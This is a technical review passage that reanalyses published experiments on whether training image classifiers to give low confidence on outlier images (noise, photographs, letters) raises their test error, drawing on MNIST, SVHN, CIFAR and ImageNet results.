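Only CEDA on MNIST passes the usual significance threshold, and only barely. One such result among eight comparisons isn't surprising. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 27%. The comparisons aren't quite independent, because CEDA and ACET are compared with the same plain network on each dataset, but the figure is still roughly right. A standard correction for eight comparisons would require a z of about 2.7.

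The rough check may also understate the evidence, because all three networks classified the same 10,000 digits. Some digits are so badly written that any network is likely to get them wrong, and such shared mistakes say nothing about which network is better. A paired test leaves them out. It uses only b, the number of images that plain training alone got wrong, and c, the number that CEDA alone got wrong:

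$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

On MNIST, c − b must be 23, but the published error rates don't determine b + c. If the two networks had no mistakes in common, then b = 51 and c = 74, and z is again 2.1. If they shared 35 mistakes, then b = 16 and c = 39, and z rises to 3.1. If CEDA repeated all 51 of the plain network's mistakes, z would be 4.8. For ACET, z could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9. A list of each network's misclassified digits would show which value is right and take up less than a page.

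### What the draft adds

Even a paired test would only compare particular trained networks. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two networks trained in the same way don't make the same number of mistakes. To attribute a difference to the method, one has to train several networks with each method and see how much they vary. The 2019 paper gives no such spread, but the draft offers a partial substitute, because it reports an earlier round of training on three of the datasets:

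| Dataset | Round | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2018 draft | 0.53% | 0.82% | 0.69% |
| | 2019 paper | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 2018 draft | 3.47% | 3.45% | 3.63% |
| | 2019 paper | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 draft | 8.78% | 8.24% | 8.51% |
| | 2019 paper | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

It is only a partial substitute because the draft used the other outlier loss, the shorter search, and 120 epochs instead of 100.

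On CIFAR-10, CEDA made 824 mistakes in the draft and 887 in the 2019 paper. That change of 63 is larger than any difference between methods in the 2019 CIFAR-10 results, so those differences can't be interpreted. The SVHN results have a similar problem, since ACET made about 42 more mistakes than plain training in the draft but 3 fewer in the 2019 paper.

The MNIST results are more consistent. Plain training made the fewest mistakes in both rounds, followed by ACET and then CEDA. From one round to the next, the number of mistakes changed by 2 for plain training, 3 for ACET and 8 for CEDA, while ACET and CEDA made 15 to 29 more mistakes than plain training. Changes this small would be unlikely if retraining alone often shifted the count by 20, so the increase in error on MNIST is probably not just due to a lucky run of plain training. But two rounds are very few, and the increase could still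 depend on the 10,000 test digits, which were the same both times.

In the draft, the MNIST increase appeared with both outlier losses and was slightly larger with the uniform target, so the ties that the logarithm of the confidence can produce are unlikely to be the cause.

The figures also don't fit the idea that mistakes increase as confidence on strange inputs falls. ACET lowered confidence further than CEDA on every set of strange inputs in the draft's MNIST results, yet it made fewer mistakes in both rounds. The differences were only 13 and 8 mistakes, though, and could easily be due to chance.

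Too little network capacity might still explain the MNIST result, since MNIST was the only dataset on which Hein and colleagues used the small LeNet. But the dataset and the network changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Training a ResNet on MNIST in all three ways would help test this explanation, as would counting the mistakes on the training images.

### The costs this experiment could miss

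The experiment is good evidence against a large increase in test error. If training on noise had doubled the error on SVHN or CIFAR-10, or raised it by a tenth on CIFAR-100, one run per method would probably have revealed it. Judging by the upper ends of the ranges above, increases of about 0.3 points on SVHN, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CIFAR-100 could have gone unnoticed. These ranges ignore the variation between training runs, so the true ranges are somewhat wider. "Does not impair" is therefore a stronger conclusion than the data support, particularly for CIFAR-100, where both observed changes were increases.

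MNIST's test set is too small to reliably detect a small increase in error unless the networks are compared image by image. Suppose outlier training really raised the error from 0.5% to 0.6%. An unpaired comparison would need about 86,000 test images per network to have an 80% chance of reaching z = 1.96, and MNIST has only 10,000. Pairing the results by image would reduce the number needed, by an amount that depends on how many mistakes the networks share. Averaging over several training runs would reduce the effect of randomness in training.

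The choice of outliers also limits the result. Blurred noise looks nothing like a digit or a frog, so a network can learn to recognise it without losing much that it needs for classification. Photographs share edges, textures and sometimes whole objects with the training images. An experiment with noise can't show how much lowering confidence on photographs would raise the test error, and the draft's figures for letters and classrooms suggest that training on noise hardly lowers confidence on such images. Hein and colleagues also used only λ = 1, so their results don't show whether a heavier penalty would raise the error more. They tested a LeNet and a ResNet on small images, which leaves large networks untested, and repeating the experiment at scale would take a lot of computation because ACET's search increases the work 42-fold.

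Repeating the original experiment would take comparatively little effort. Hein and colleagues released Python code for the paper in April 2019 and last updated it that July. Training ten networks per method on MNIST and saving the misclassified digits each time would provide the missing spread and paired comparison. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) already provides some evidence against a stable gap of 23 mistakes. It reports an MNIST accuracy of 99.4% for plain training, CEDA and ACET, so given rounding, their error counts could differ by at most about ten.

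## Other measurements on MNIST and SVHN

Thirteen years before Hein and colleagues presented their results at CVPR, another group tried to lower the test error of digit classifiers by training them to give low confidence on images outside their classes. Whether this worked depended mostly on what those images looked like.

### Non-examples for a support vector machine

Weston, Collobert and colleagues (2006), in *Inference with the Universum*, used support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier. A two-class SVM computes one number f(x) for each image and takes the class from its sign. Where f(x) is zero it favours neither class, so zero corresponds to a neural network's uniform prediction. To the labelled images Weston and colleagues added non-examples, images that belong to neither class, and they called this collection the Universum. Training then minimises

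$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr) + C_U\sum_j \max\bigl(0,\,|f(x_j^*)|-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

The first term penalises large weights. The second adds a loss for each labelled image $x_i$, with label $y_i$ equal to +1 or −1, unless it lies on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The third adds a loss for each non-example $x_j^*$ whose f is further than ε from zero. With ε = 0.1, a non-example at f = 0.5 has a loss of 0.4 and one at f = 0.05 has none. The factor $C_U$ has the same role as the outlier weight λ. An ordinary SVM algorithm needs little change to handle the third term. It takes each non-example twice, once with each label, and the contradictory labels pull f towards zero from both sides.

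Many classifiers can fit a small training set of digits equally well, so choosing among them requires other information. Non-examples can provide prior knowledge about which features matter that would be hard to write down as a formula.

The task was to tell 5s from 8s in MNIST, with four kinds of non-examples. Noise images had uniformly random pixels. "Other digits" were the remaining eight classes. For the pixelwise images, Weston and colleagues drew each pixel separately from the values it takes in the training set. The averages blended a random 5 with a random 8. The test errors for different numbers of training images were:

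| Non-examples | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96% | 1.38% | 0.99% | 0.83% |
| Noise | 1.95% | 1.37% | 0.99% | 0.82% |
| Other digits | 1.60% | 1.10% | 0.75% | 0.55% |
| Pixelwise | 1.72% | 1.17% | 0.81% | 0.64% |
| Averages | 1.68% | 0.99% | 0.73% | 0.57% |

Noise had almost no effect. As shown earlier, for a linear classifier, noise that is independent across pixels acts like weight decay, which an SVM already has. Weston and colleagues reach a similar result for a squared penalty, but their digit experiments used a nonlinear SVM, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

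With 3,000 training images, the other digits cut the error by a third. The averages did nearly as well without any outside data, although they lie between the two classes, where one might expect outliers to do the most harm. The number of outliers mattered less than their kind. With 3,000 training images, the error was 0.66% with 500 averages, 0.57% with 5,000, and 0.58% with 10,000.

Weston and colleagues chose $C_U$ on validation images. If non-examples had been harmful, they could have ended up with a small $C_U$, which would have hidden the harm. The table is therefore good evidence that non-examples can lower digit error, but not that they never raise it.

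A further experiment used one digit class at a time as the Universum. With 1,000 training images, the plain SVM's average error over ten training samples was 1.19%. Adding 3s lowered it to 0.62%, adding 6s lowered it to 0.84%, and every other digit lowered it at least slightly. With only 200 training images, 6s lowered the error from 3.03% to 2.40%, but 2s and 7s raised it to about 3.2%. On the full training set, the plain SVM made 4 mistakes on 1,865 test digits, compared with 1 for the best choice (3s) and 5 for the worst (0s). These counts are too small to rank the digits, especially since they are the best test errors found.

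Weston and colleagues attribute the success of the 3s to their shape. A 3 contains most of the strokes that 5s and 8s share, so pushing f towards zero on 3s reduces the weight of strokes that don't separate the two classes. The same effect was harmful in the two-feature example above, where outliers drew weight away from the better feature. *An Analysis of Inference with the Universum* (Chapelle, Agarwal and colleagues, 2007) links the algorithm to an SVM in a projected subspace. This fits that explanation, since a projection discards some directions in image space.

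### The same idea in deep networks

Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Universum Prescription*, applied the Universum to neural networks. One of their three methods trains towards a uniform target on outliers, the same target Outlier Exposure uses. They didn't test it on digits, but their results on photographs show how far the SVM finding applies to neural networks. For CIFAR they drew outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, and presented an outlier with probability 0.2 at each draw, which gives one outlier for every four labelled images, or a λ of 0.25.

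Training on outliers with a uniform target lowered the test error of a 21-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 37.58% to 36.23%. It also raised the training error from 0.09% to 4.91%, so the outliers made the training images harder to memorise. On CIFAR-10 the test error rose from 7.02% to 7.59%. By the rough check used for the 2019 results, these changes in test error are 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors respectively, so neither is firmly established. Across all seven comparisons in the paper, the uniform target lowered the test error in two and raised it in five. A variant that gave outliers an extra class had lower test errors, 6.66% on CIFAR-10 and 32.84% on CIFAR-100.

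The largest rise in test error was on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. When Zhang and LeCun used the dataset's unlabelled images, which may include the known classes, as outliers, the error rose from 31.16% to 36.54%. With Tiny Images as outliers instead, it fell from 31.16% to 30.15%. Overlap between the outliers and the known classes is harmless under a uniform target if the training data is unlimited, but STL-10's labelled set is small. Zhang and LeCun also mention the different sizes of the two outlier sets as a possible factor.

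### Photographs and generated images as outliers for SVHN

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, measured how training with an outlier term affects classification on SVHN itself. Their term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output, which differs from the uniform-target cross-entropy only by a constant and so trains the network in the same way. They warned that the term might damage classification, but expected deep networks to be flexible enough to avoid this.

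With CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers in training, the SVHN error of a 13-layer VGG network (a plain stack of convolutional layers) fell from 6.18% to 5.77%, and that of AlexNet, an older and shallower design, fell from 7.86% to 6.23%. The outlier training also made VGG better at distinguishing house numbers from photographs of scenes, which it had never trained on, raising the AUROC from 0.618 to 1.000.

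The AlexNet improvement is about 424 fewer mistakes, or more than seven standard errors, so the choice of test images can't explain it. The VGG improvement is about 107 fewer mistakes, or only two standard errors. Both plain networks were rather weak, with around twice the error of the plain SVHN network in the 2019 paper, and a network that overfits benefits more from any extra regularization.

Lee and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with two batch sizes and three learning rates, and chose the settings that gave the best detection on validation images. They didn't choose λ for its accuracy, which makes the comparison of test errors fairer. But they reported the best test result for each method, and outlier training had many more settings to try.

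Lee and colleagues also trained without collected outliers, instead producing them during training with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. A discriminator was trained to tell these images from real ones. The generator was trained to make images that the discriminator would classify as real and on which the classifier's output was close to uniform. The first objective keeps the images near the real data, and the second keeps them out of its dense regions. On MNIST, some images from such a generator still looked like digits, so the outliers can come very close to real data. Lee and colleagues give no MNIST accuracy, but on SVHN the VGG error with generated outliers was 6.19%, practically the same as with plain training.

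This method was hard to transfer to another network. When Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tried it with a ResNet, they couldn't bring the SVHN error below 30%. They used VGG instead and got 4.2%, which they compare with the results of methods on a ResNet. The failure may have come from training three networks jointly, which is delicate even without an outlier term.

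### Letters as outliers for MNIST

Handwritten letters are more demanding outliers than noise because they have the same pen strokes as digits, and a few have the same shape. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network, LeNet++, on MNIST, using letters as outliers with a uniform target. Letters and digits had equal weight in the loss.

Confidence fell sharply on Devanagari characters, which the network hadn't seen in training. Their average entropy rose from 0.318 to 1.984, where 0 is a fully certain output and 2.30 is a uniform one over ten classes. On MNIST test digits it rose only from 0.015 to 0.050. Training with letters as outliers also protected the network against overconfidence on CIFAR images, but training with CIFAR images didn't protect it on letters.

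The effect on test error is harder to establish because Dhamija and colleagues report a different measure. They set a confidence threshold that lets through a fixed share of unknown images, then report the share of digits that pass it with the right label. Removing the threshold can only add correct digits, so ordinary accuracy is at least as high as any of these figures. The highest figures imply an accuracy of at least 96.41% for plain training and at least 98.06% with letters as outliers. Because these are only lower bounds, either method could have the higher accuracy.

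The count for the letter-trained network barely changes near its maximum. Allowing ten times as many photographs through adds only two digits in 10,000, so the network's test error is probably not far below 1.94%. The count for the plain network was still rising, so its test error could be much lower than 3.59%, and the difference between the two networks' test errors remains unknown.

### A closer repeat of the 2019 experiment

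Meinke and Hein came closest to repeating the 2019 comparison, and Hein co-wrote both papers. They again trained LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet on SVHN, for 100 epochs with weight decay. They added Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing and is harder to classify. When training with outliers from Tiny Images, they put equal numbers of labelled images and outliers in each batch, which corresponds to λ = 1. They also ran a version of ACET on unblurred noise.

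Their own method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), changes the classifier's output as well as its training. Let $s_k(x)$ be the network's softmax probability for class k, and let $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ be estimates of how densely real images and outliers occur at x. CCU outputs

$$\frac{s_k(x)\,g_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,g_{\text{out}}(x)}{g_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, g_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

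This is the ideal output for a uniform target, with estimates in place of the true densities. Each estimate is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps, and Meinke and Hein make every outlier bump at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution bump. Far from the training data, $g_{\text{in}}$ therefore shrinks much faster than $g_{\text{out}}$, and the output approaches uniform even if the network is a fully certain ReLU network. With ten classes and λ = 1, confidence can't exceed 0.11 wherever $g_{\text{out}}$ is at least 90 times $g_{\text{in}}$.

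As in the ideal case, the formula preserves the ranking of the classes by confidence, so the guarantee itself does not reduce accuracy. Twenty SVHN test images got a confidence below 0.11, but each still counts as correct if the right digit has the highest confidence, even by a small margin. Any change in test error must come from training the network and the densities together.

The test errors, which Meinke and Hein round to one decimal, are single figures without a spread:

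| Training | Outliers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 0.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| ACET | noise | 0.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| ACET | Tiny Images | 0.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | Tiny Images | 0.7% | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| CCU | Tiny Images | 0.6% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

Outlier Exposure shows the strongest sign of a real rise in test error in any of the digit studies. Its error rises by about 312 mistakes, or seven standard errors, on SVHN and by nearly three standard errors on Fashion-MNIST.

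Low confidence on photographs may not explain the 4.1% test error. CCU was trained on the same collection and had a test error of only 3.0%, yet it separated SVHN digits from CIFAR-10 photographs just as well, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 for both methods. However, CCU's density estimates contribute to this separation, which may leave the network with less to learn about outliers.

The training code may also have contributed to the rise in error. Meinke and Hein trained Outlier Exposure with its inventors' published code, adapted to their choice of network, so its settings may have differed from those for plain training. The settings seem unlikely to be bad in general, because the same method lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.7%, but they could still have suited digits badly. Running the published code on SVHN with λ = 0 would show how much of the rise the outliers cause.

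### The digit results together

The next table converts all the differences into mistakes per 10,000 test images. A plus sign means outlier training made more mistakes than plain training. The SVM rows are for 3,000 training images and only two classes. The figures from Meinke and Hein could be off by up to 10 because of rounding.

| Study | Outliers | Classifier | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
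| Weston and colleagues | noise | SVM | −1 | |
| Weston and colleagues | other digits | SVM | −28 | |
| Weston and colleagues | pixelwise images | SVM | −19 | |
| Weston and colleagues | averages of 5s and 8s | SVM | −26 | |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | VGG | | −41 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | | −163 |
| Lee and colleagues | generated images | VGG | | +1 |
| Hein and colleagues | noise (CEDA / ACET) | LeNet, ResNet | +23 / +15 | −3 / −1 |
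| Meinke and Hein | noise (ACET) | LeNet, ResNet | +10 | +10 |
| Meinke and Hein | Tiny Images (ACET) | LeNet, ResNet | +10 | +30 |
| Meinke and Hein | Tiny Images (Outlier Exposure) | LeNet, ResNet | +20 | +120 |
| Meinke and Hein | Tiny Images (CCU) | LeNet, ResNet | +10 | +10 |

The rise in MNIST test error reported in 2019 also appears in all four rows of Meinke and Hein's results, at a similar size. These rows are weaker support than four independent comparisons would be, because they all use the same plainly trained network as the baseline. If that network happened to do well, all four differences would be positive. In three of the rows, the difference before rounding could also be close to zero. In the 2020 paper on certified detection, plain training, CEDA and ACET had the same MNIST accuracy to one decimal place. A rise of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points for LeNet is plausible on this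 evidence but not established.

On SVHN, the test error rose in some cases and fell in others. Noise outliers changed it by at most about 0.1 percentage points in either paper. The large changes, both increases and decreases, occurred when the outliers were photographs.

MNIST is a weak test partly because its digits are easy to classify. A method that harms the network raises the test error only on images where two classes already have close scores, and MNIST has few of these. The method could therefore shrink the correct class's lead on thousands of digits, and the network could still make only about 50 mistakes.

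The other difficulty is that a small rise in error is hard to distinguish from chance. If outlier training raised the error by a tenth on both datasets, a network would make 5 extra mistakes on MNIST, which is half a standard error. On SVHN, where the error starts at 2.9%, it would make about 75 extra mistakes, or 1.9 standard errors. If SVHN had only 10,000 test images, the same rise would be 1.2 standard errors. SVHN's higher error and larger test set both make the rise easier to detect, and its extra digits could serve as a second test set for networks that haven't trained on them.

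## Experiments with photographs as outliers

Photographs changed the SVHN error much more than noise did, but researchers still have a good reason to use them as outliers, because a network learns little from noise about other kinds of strange images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried using images distorted with noise as outliers. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outliers no better than before. Large, varied collections of real images worked much better, and they called this method Outlier Exposure.

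### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Hendrycks and colleagues trained their image classifiers towards the uniform target with λ = 0.5, which gives the average outlier half the weight of the average labelled image. For CIFAR, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Zhang and LeCun had used. CIFAR's images come from the same collection, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed every photograph that appears in CIFAR.

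They trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They then fine-tuned a copy for ten more epochs with the outlier term. In an appendix they add a third network, which trained with outliers from the start:

| Training | Test error | Mistakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.16% | 516 | 34.94% |
| Plain, then fine-tuned with outliers | 5.27% | 527 | 9.50% |
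| With outliers from scratch | 4.26% | 426 | 6.15% |

False alarms are the CIFAR-10 test images whose confidence falls below a threshold that flags 95% of the strange images. Both kinds of outlier training greatly reduced their number, so the outlier term was strong enough to affect confidence.

By the rough check used for the 2019 results, the 11 extra mistakes after fine-tuning are a third of a standard error, so the true change in test error could be anything from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. Training from scratch with outliers led to 90 fewer mistakes than plain training, a difference of 3.0 standard errors. The three test errors are reported without a spread across training runs, so part of this gain could still be due to chance variation between runs.

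Fine-tuning raised the test error only slightly, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues chose a λ for which the effect on accuracy was negligible. The result still shows that such a value exists and can greatly improve detection. How quickly the error would rise with a larger λ is unknown. The choice of λ doesn't explain the gain in accuracy from training from scratch, because selecting for a negligible effect wouldn't favour a large improvement.

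Fine-tuning also gives the outliers little chance to change the network. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.1 in the original training and 0.001 in fine-tuning, and fell gradually in both. Fine-tuning lasted a tenth as long, so for gradients of the same size, its updates add up to about a thousandth of those in the original training. The fine-tuned network probably still makes most of the plain network's mistakes. Training from scratch is a better test of whether the outlier term harms or helps what a network learns about its classes.

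### Low confidence or more photographs

The network trained from scratch with outliers learned to give low confidence on them, but it also processed far more photographs than the plain network. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their experiments often used around 1% of Tiny Images, or about 800,000 photographs, because fine-tuning was brief. At the same rate, 100 epochs would use about eight million, compared with 50,000 labelled images. Even without labels, a network could learn useful features from that many photographs, such as edges, textures and shapes.

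Meinke and Hein's results suggest that the effect on test error depends on how much the photographs resemble the training images. Outlier Exposure lowered their test error on CIFAR-10 but raised it on SVHN, although the outliers came from the same collection and the target was uniform both times. Web photographs have much more in common with CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks than with SVHN's house numbers. This comparison is only suggestive, given the doubts about their SVHN settings.

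Zhang and LeCun used Tiny Images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The test error rose when they trained the classifier to give each outlier equal probability in all ten classes, and fell when they assigned the outliers to an extra class. Training on more photographs was therefore not enough to lower the error in their experiment. The extra class doesn't separate the effect of the photographs from that of low confidence, because it also takes probability away from the ten real classes.

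A cleaner control would keep the photographs, λ and the loss function, and change only the target. One could label each outlier with the class to which a plainly trained network assigns the highest probability, then train a new network from scratch with these labels instead of the uniform target. The new network would learn to be confident on the same photographs. An error near 4.3% would suggest that the gain comes from the photographs, and an error near 5.2% would suggest that it comes from low confidence. The labels would add no outside knowledge about the classes, because the network that assigns them was trained only on the 50,000 training images. They could still affect the error themselves, since a photograph of a frog would usually get the right label, while a photograph of a church would get a meaningless one.

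The opposite control keeps the uniform target but removes the natural content from the outliers. In the noise experiments of Hein and colleagues, which come close to this control, CEDA lowered the CIFAR-10 error in only one of two rounds. Low confidence on noise, at least, doesn't reliably produce a gain of 0.9 points.

Another useful control would be to send the photographs through the network with λ = 0. Wide ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using averages over the current batch. Outliers that share a batch with labelled images can therefore influence training even when they add nothing to the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues ran none of these controls, so the cause of the gain they found when training from scratch is unknown.

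### Three runs per method in OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a benchmark for OOD detection with public code and a leaderboard. Its second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), trained each method three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a set of 200 classes from the photograph collection ImageNet. It used a ResNet-18 and a standard recipe of 100 epochs, except where a method had its own official settings.

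They chose the outliers more strictly than Hendrycks and colleagues had. For CIFAR, they started from 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 that a database of word meanings linked to CIFAR's classes. For ImageNet-200, the outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes. The test errors below follow from the accuracies in the paper, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
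|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.94% ± 0.30 | 22.75% ± 0.10 | 13.63% ± 0.08 |
| Outlier Exposure | 5.37% ± 0.26 | 23.16% ± 0.42 | 14.18% ± 0.21 |
| MCD | 5.05% ± 0.04 | 24.17% ± 0.04 | 13.88% ± 0.17 |
| MixOE | 5.45% ± 0.32 | 24.87% ± 0.06 | 14.29% ± 0.07 |
| UDG | 7.64% ± 0.84 | 28.46% ± 0.64 | 31.89% ± 1.24 |

Every method that used outliers had a higher average error than plain training on every dataset. For Outlier Exposure, the rise was between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. To see whether luck in training could explain it, divide each rise by its standard error,

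$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{plain}}^2 + s_{\text{OE}}^2}{3}},$$

where the two s are the standard deviations in the table. The result is 1.9 on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 4.2 on ImageNet-200. With so few runs, 1.96 is too lenient a threshold. The right one is about 2.8 if both methods vary equally between runs, and as high as 4.3 if only one of them varies. The CIFAR results are therefore inconclusive taken separately, and the ImageNet-200 result is fairly strong. The average rise over the three datasets is 0.46 points, or 3.8 standard errors, so a small real increase in this set-up is likely.

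Something other than the low confidence may cause the higher test error. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested methods that change the training to improve outlier detection without using any outlier images. All eight of these methods for which they report CIFAR-100 accuracy were less accurate than plain training, and only two were more accurate than Outlier Exposure. Standard training settings are likely to suit plain training particularly well, so almost any change to the loss might reduce accuracy somewhat until someone adjusts the other settings to match. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each method.

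When training stopped is a less likely cause. The team set aside some test images to select the best version of each network during training, which guards against training a method for too long but doesn't help one that needed more than 100 epochs.

MCD, MixOE and UDG do more than lower confidence on outliers. MCD trains two output layers to disagree on them, MixOE blends outliers with labelled images, and UDG groups outliers and training images by similarity. UDG's error on ImageNet-200 more than doubled, but the whole increase can't be attributed to the outlier term because UDG makes other changes too. MCD's error on CIFAR-100 rose by 1.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance given the small spread in its results, but its other changes may also have contributed.

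Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy and didn't always improve detection. On ImageNet-200, the AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.848 for test outliers that are hard to tell from the known classes, but fell from 0.901 to 0.890 for easier ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues didn't test outlier training on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, because there are few suitable training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers.

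The choice of outliers may explain why test error rose on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD, while Hendrycks and colleagues saw a gain when training from scratch. They used Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR was drawn from, which probably contains many more photographs of CIFAR's classes. OpenOOD's outliers come from another collection and exclude related classes. If the gain came from seeing more photographs, those in Tiny Images would presumably help most because they are so close to CIFAR. The networks and training settings also differ, though, and either could be responsible.

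### Measurements from 2026

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, used a smaller and more practical problem than the standard benchmarks, which have many labelled images per class and well-tested settings. The task was to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The training set has 8,527 images and the test set has 3,135. The outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misjudge with high confidence. All the networks started from a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet images.

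Shah reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the five classes, in which a rare disease counts as much as a common one:

| Training | Outliers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | none | 0.934 |
| Outlier Exposure | uniform target | 0.936 |
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs | none | 0.942 |
| The same with a sixth output | own class | 0.944 |

The network with an explicit outlier class was more accurate than the one trained with Outlier Exposure by 0.008, mostly because it also replaces softmax with separate outputs, each of which gives the probability of one class independently of the others. That change alone raised accuracy from 0.934 to 0.942. Each way of using outliers raised accuracy by 0.002 over the most similar network trained without them.

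A gain of 0.002 is too small to interpret, because the standard error of a difference between two networks on this test set is about 0.007, even before allowing for variation between training runs. Shah suggests that training with outliers can act as mild regularisation, but his figures are equally compatible with no effect or a small loss. They do show that Outlier Exposure greatly improved detection without a large drop in accuracy. For example, the AUROC for photographs of flowers rose from 0.415, which is worse than chance, to 0.826.

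Some settings failed. When Shah combined a large λ with a high learning rate, the network's output became nearly uniform on the leaves as well as on the outliers. Training with outliers from the start, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend when time allows, didn't converge stably on his roughly 10,000 images. He had to start from the plain network, lower the learning rate and train it on classification before the outlier term took effect.

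For an ideal classifier, the uniform target is harmless at any λ, so these failures must come from the training process or the limits of the network. They fit the concern that the two loss terms can conflict during training. The accuracy of 0.936 therefore comes from a configuration that Shah selected because it worked. Without such tuning, Outlier Exposure could reduce accuracy on a small dataset by much more than the table shows.

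An October 2026 paper gives accuracies with and without outliers for three training methods on CIFAR-100. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet50 for 200 epochs and saved its weights after each one. They then continued for 50 epochs, either with ordinary fine-tuning or by searching for the best weighted combination of the saved networks. Their own method extends the search so that it can adjust the dominant part of certain weight matrices separately. In the runs with Outlier Exposure, they used 300,000 photographs from Tiny Images. As test errors, their results are:

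| Last stage | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.06% | 26.06% |
| Weighted combination | 27.45% | 30.06% |
| Weighted combination, corrected | 24.96% | 27.31% |

According to the reported figures, ordinary fine-tuning with outliers did not raise the test error. But the two networks made exactly the same number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images, and Shinohara and Aizawa don't comment on this. The networks weren't identical, since their detection scores differ, and two different networks with similar accuracy would tie exactly in only about one in a hundred comparisons. The tie could be a coincidence or a copying error, and it is worth checking before anyone cites it as evidence that Outlier Exposure doesn't raise test error.

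Even if the figure is right, the outlier term may have been too weak to produce a visible rise in test error. The paper doesn't give the term's weight, λ. With ordinary fine-tuning, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC by only 0.012 to 0.028 on the three sets of strange images, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues raised their CIFAR-100 average from 0.731 to 0.879.

The other two methods made 261 and 235 more mistakes with outliers. Each increase is about four standard errors by the rough check, although there is again only one figure per setting. Limited capacity could explain why these methods made more mistakes and ordinary fine-tuning did not. Ordinary fine-tuning can change each of the network's millions of weights separately, while the combinations can vary in at most a few hundred directions. That leaves much less room to reduce both loss terms, if the outlier term was active during the search.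 If it was active only while the saved networks were training, those networks may have been worse to begin with. Reporting the saved networks' accuracy would help to decide between these explanations.

### Why a correlation across models doesn't measure the cost

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 existing classifiers, instead of adding outliers to the training, to see whether the more accurate ones are worse at detecting outliers. All 56 were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes. The researchers applied 21 detection methods to each network and measured the AUROC on eight sets of outlier images.

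Across all networks and methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 for accuracies up to that of the standard recipe, 76.19%, and −0.082 above it. So detection tended to improve with accuracy at first and then decline slightly.

Krumpl and colleagues point out that none of the 56 networks had been optimised for OOD detection. Their detection methods work on finished networks without changing the weights. The study therefore contains no pair of networks that differ only in the outlier term, so the 0.04 is not evidence that outlier training does not raise test error.

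Adding outlier-trained networks to the comparison wouldn't solve the problem, as a small invented example shows. Two recipes produce networks with different accuracies, and outlier training lowers the accuracy of each by one percentage point while raising its AUROC:

| Recipe | Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plain | 70% | 0.75 |
| A | with outliers | 69% | 0.80 |
| B | plain | 76% | 0.85 |
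| B | with outliers | 75% | 0.90 |

Across the four networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.6, so the more accurate networks tend to detect outliers better, even though outlier training lowered accuracy under both recipes. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between A and B, which is unrelated to outliers. Similarly, the positive correlation among the less accurate of the 56 networks comes largely from adversarially trained ones, whose training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. Measuring how outlier training affects test error with these 56 recipes would require training each network again with an outlier term and comparing its test error with that of the version trained without one.

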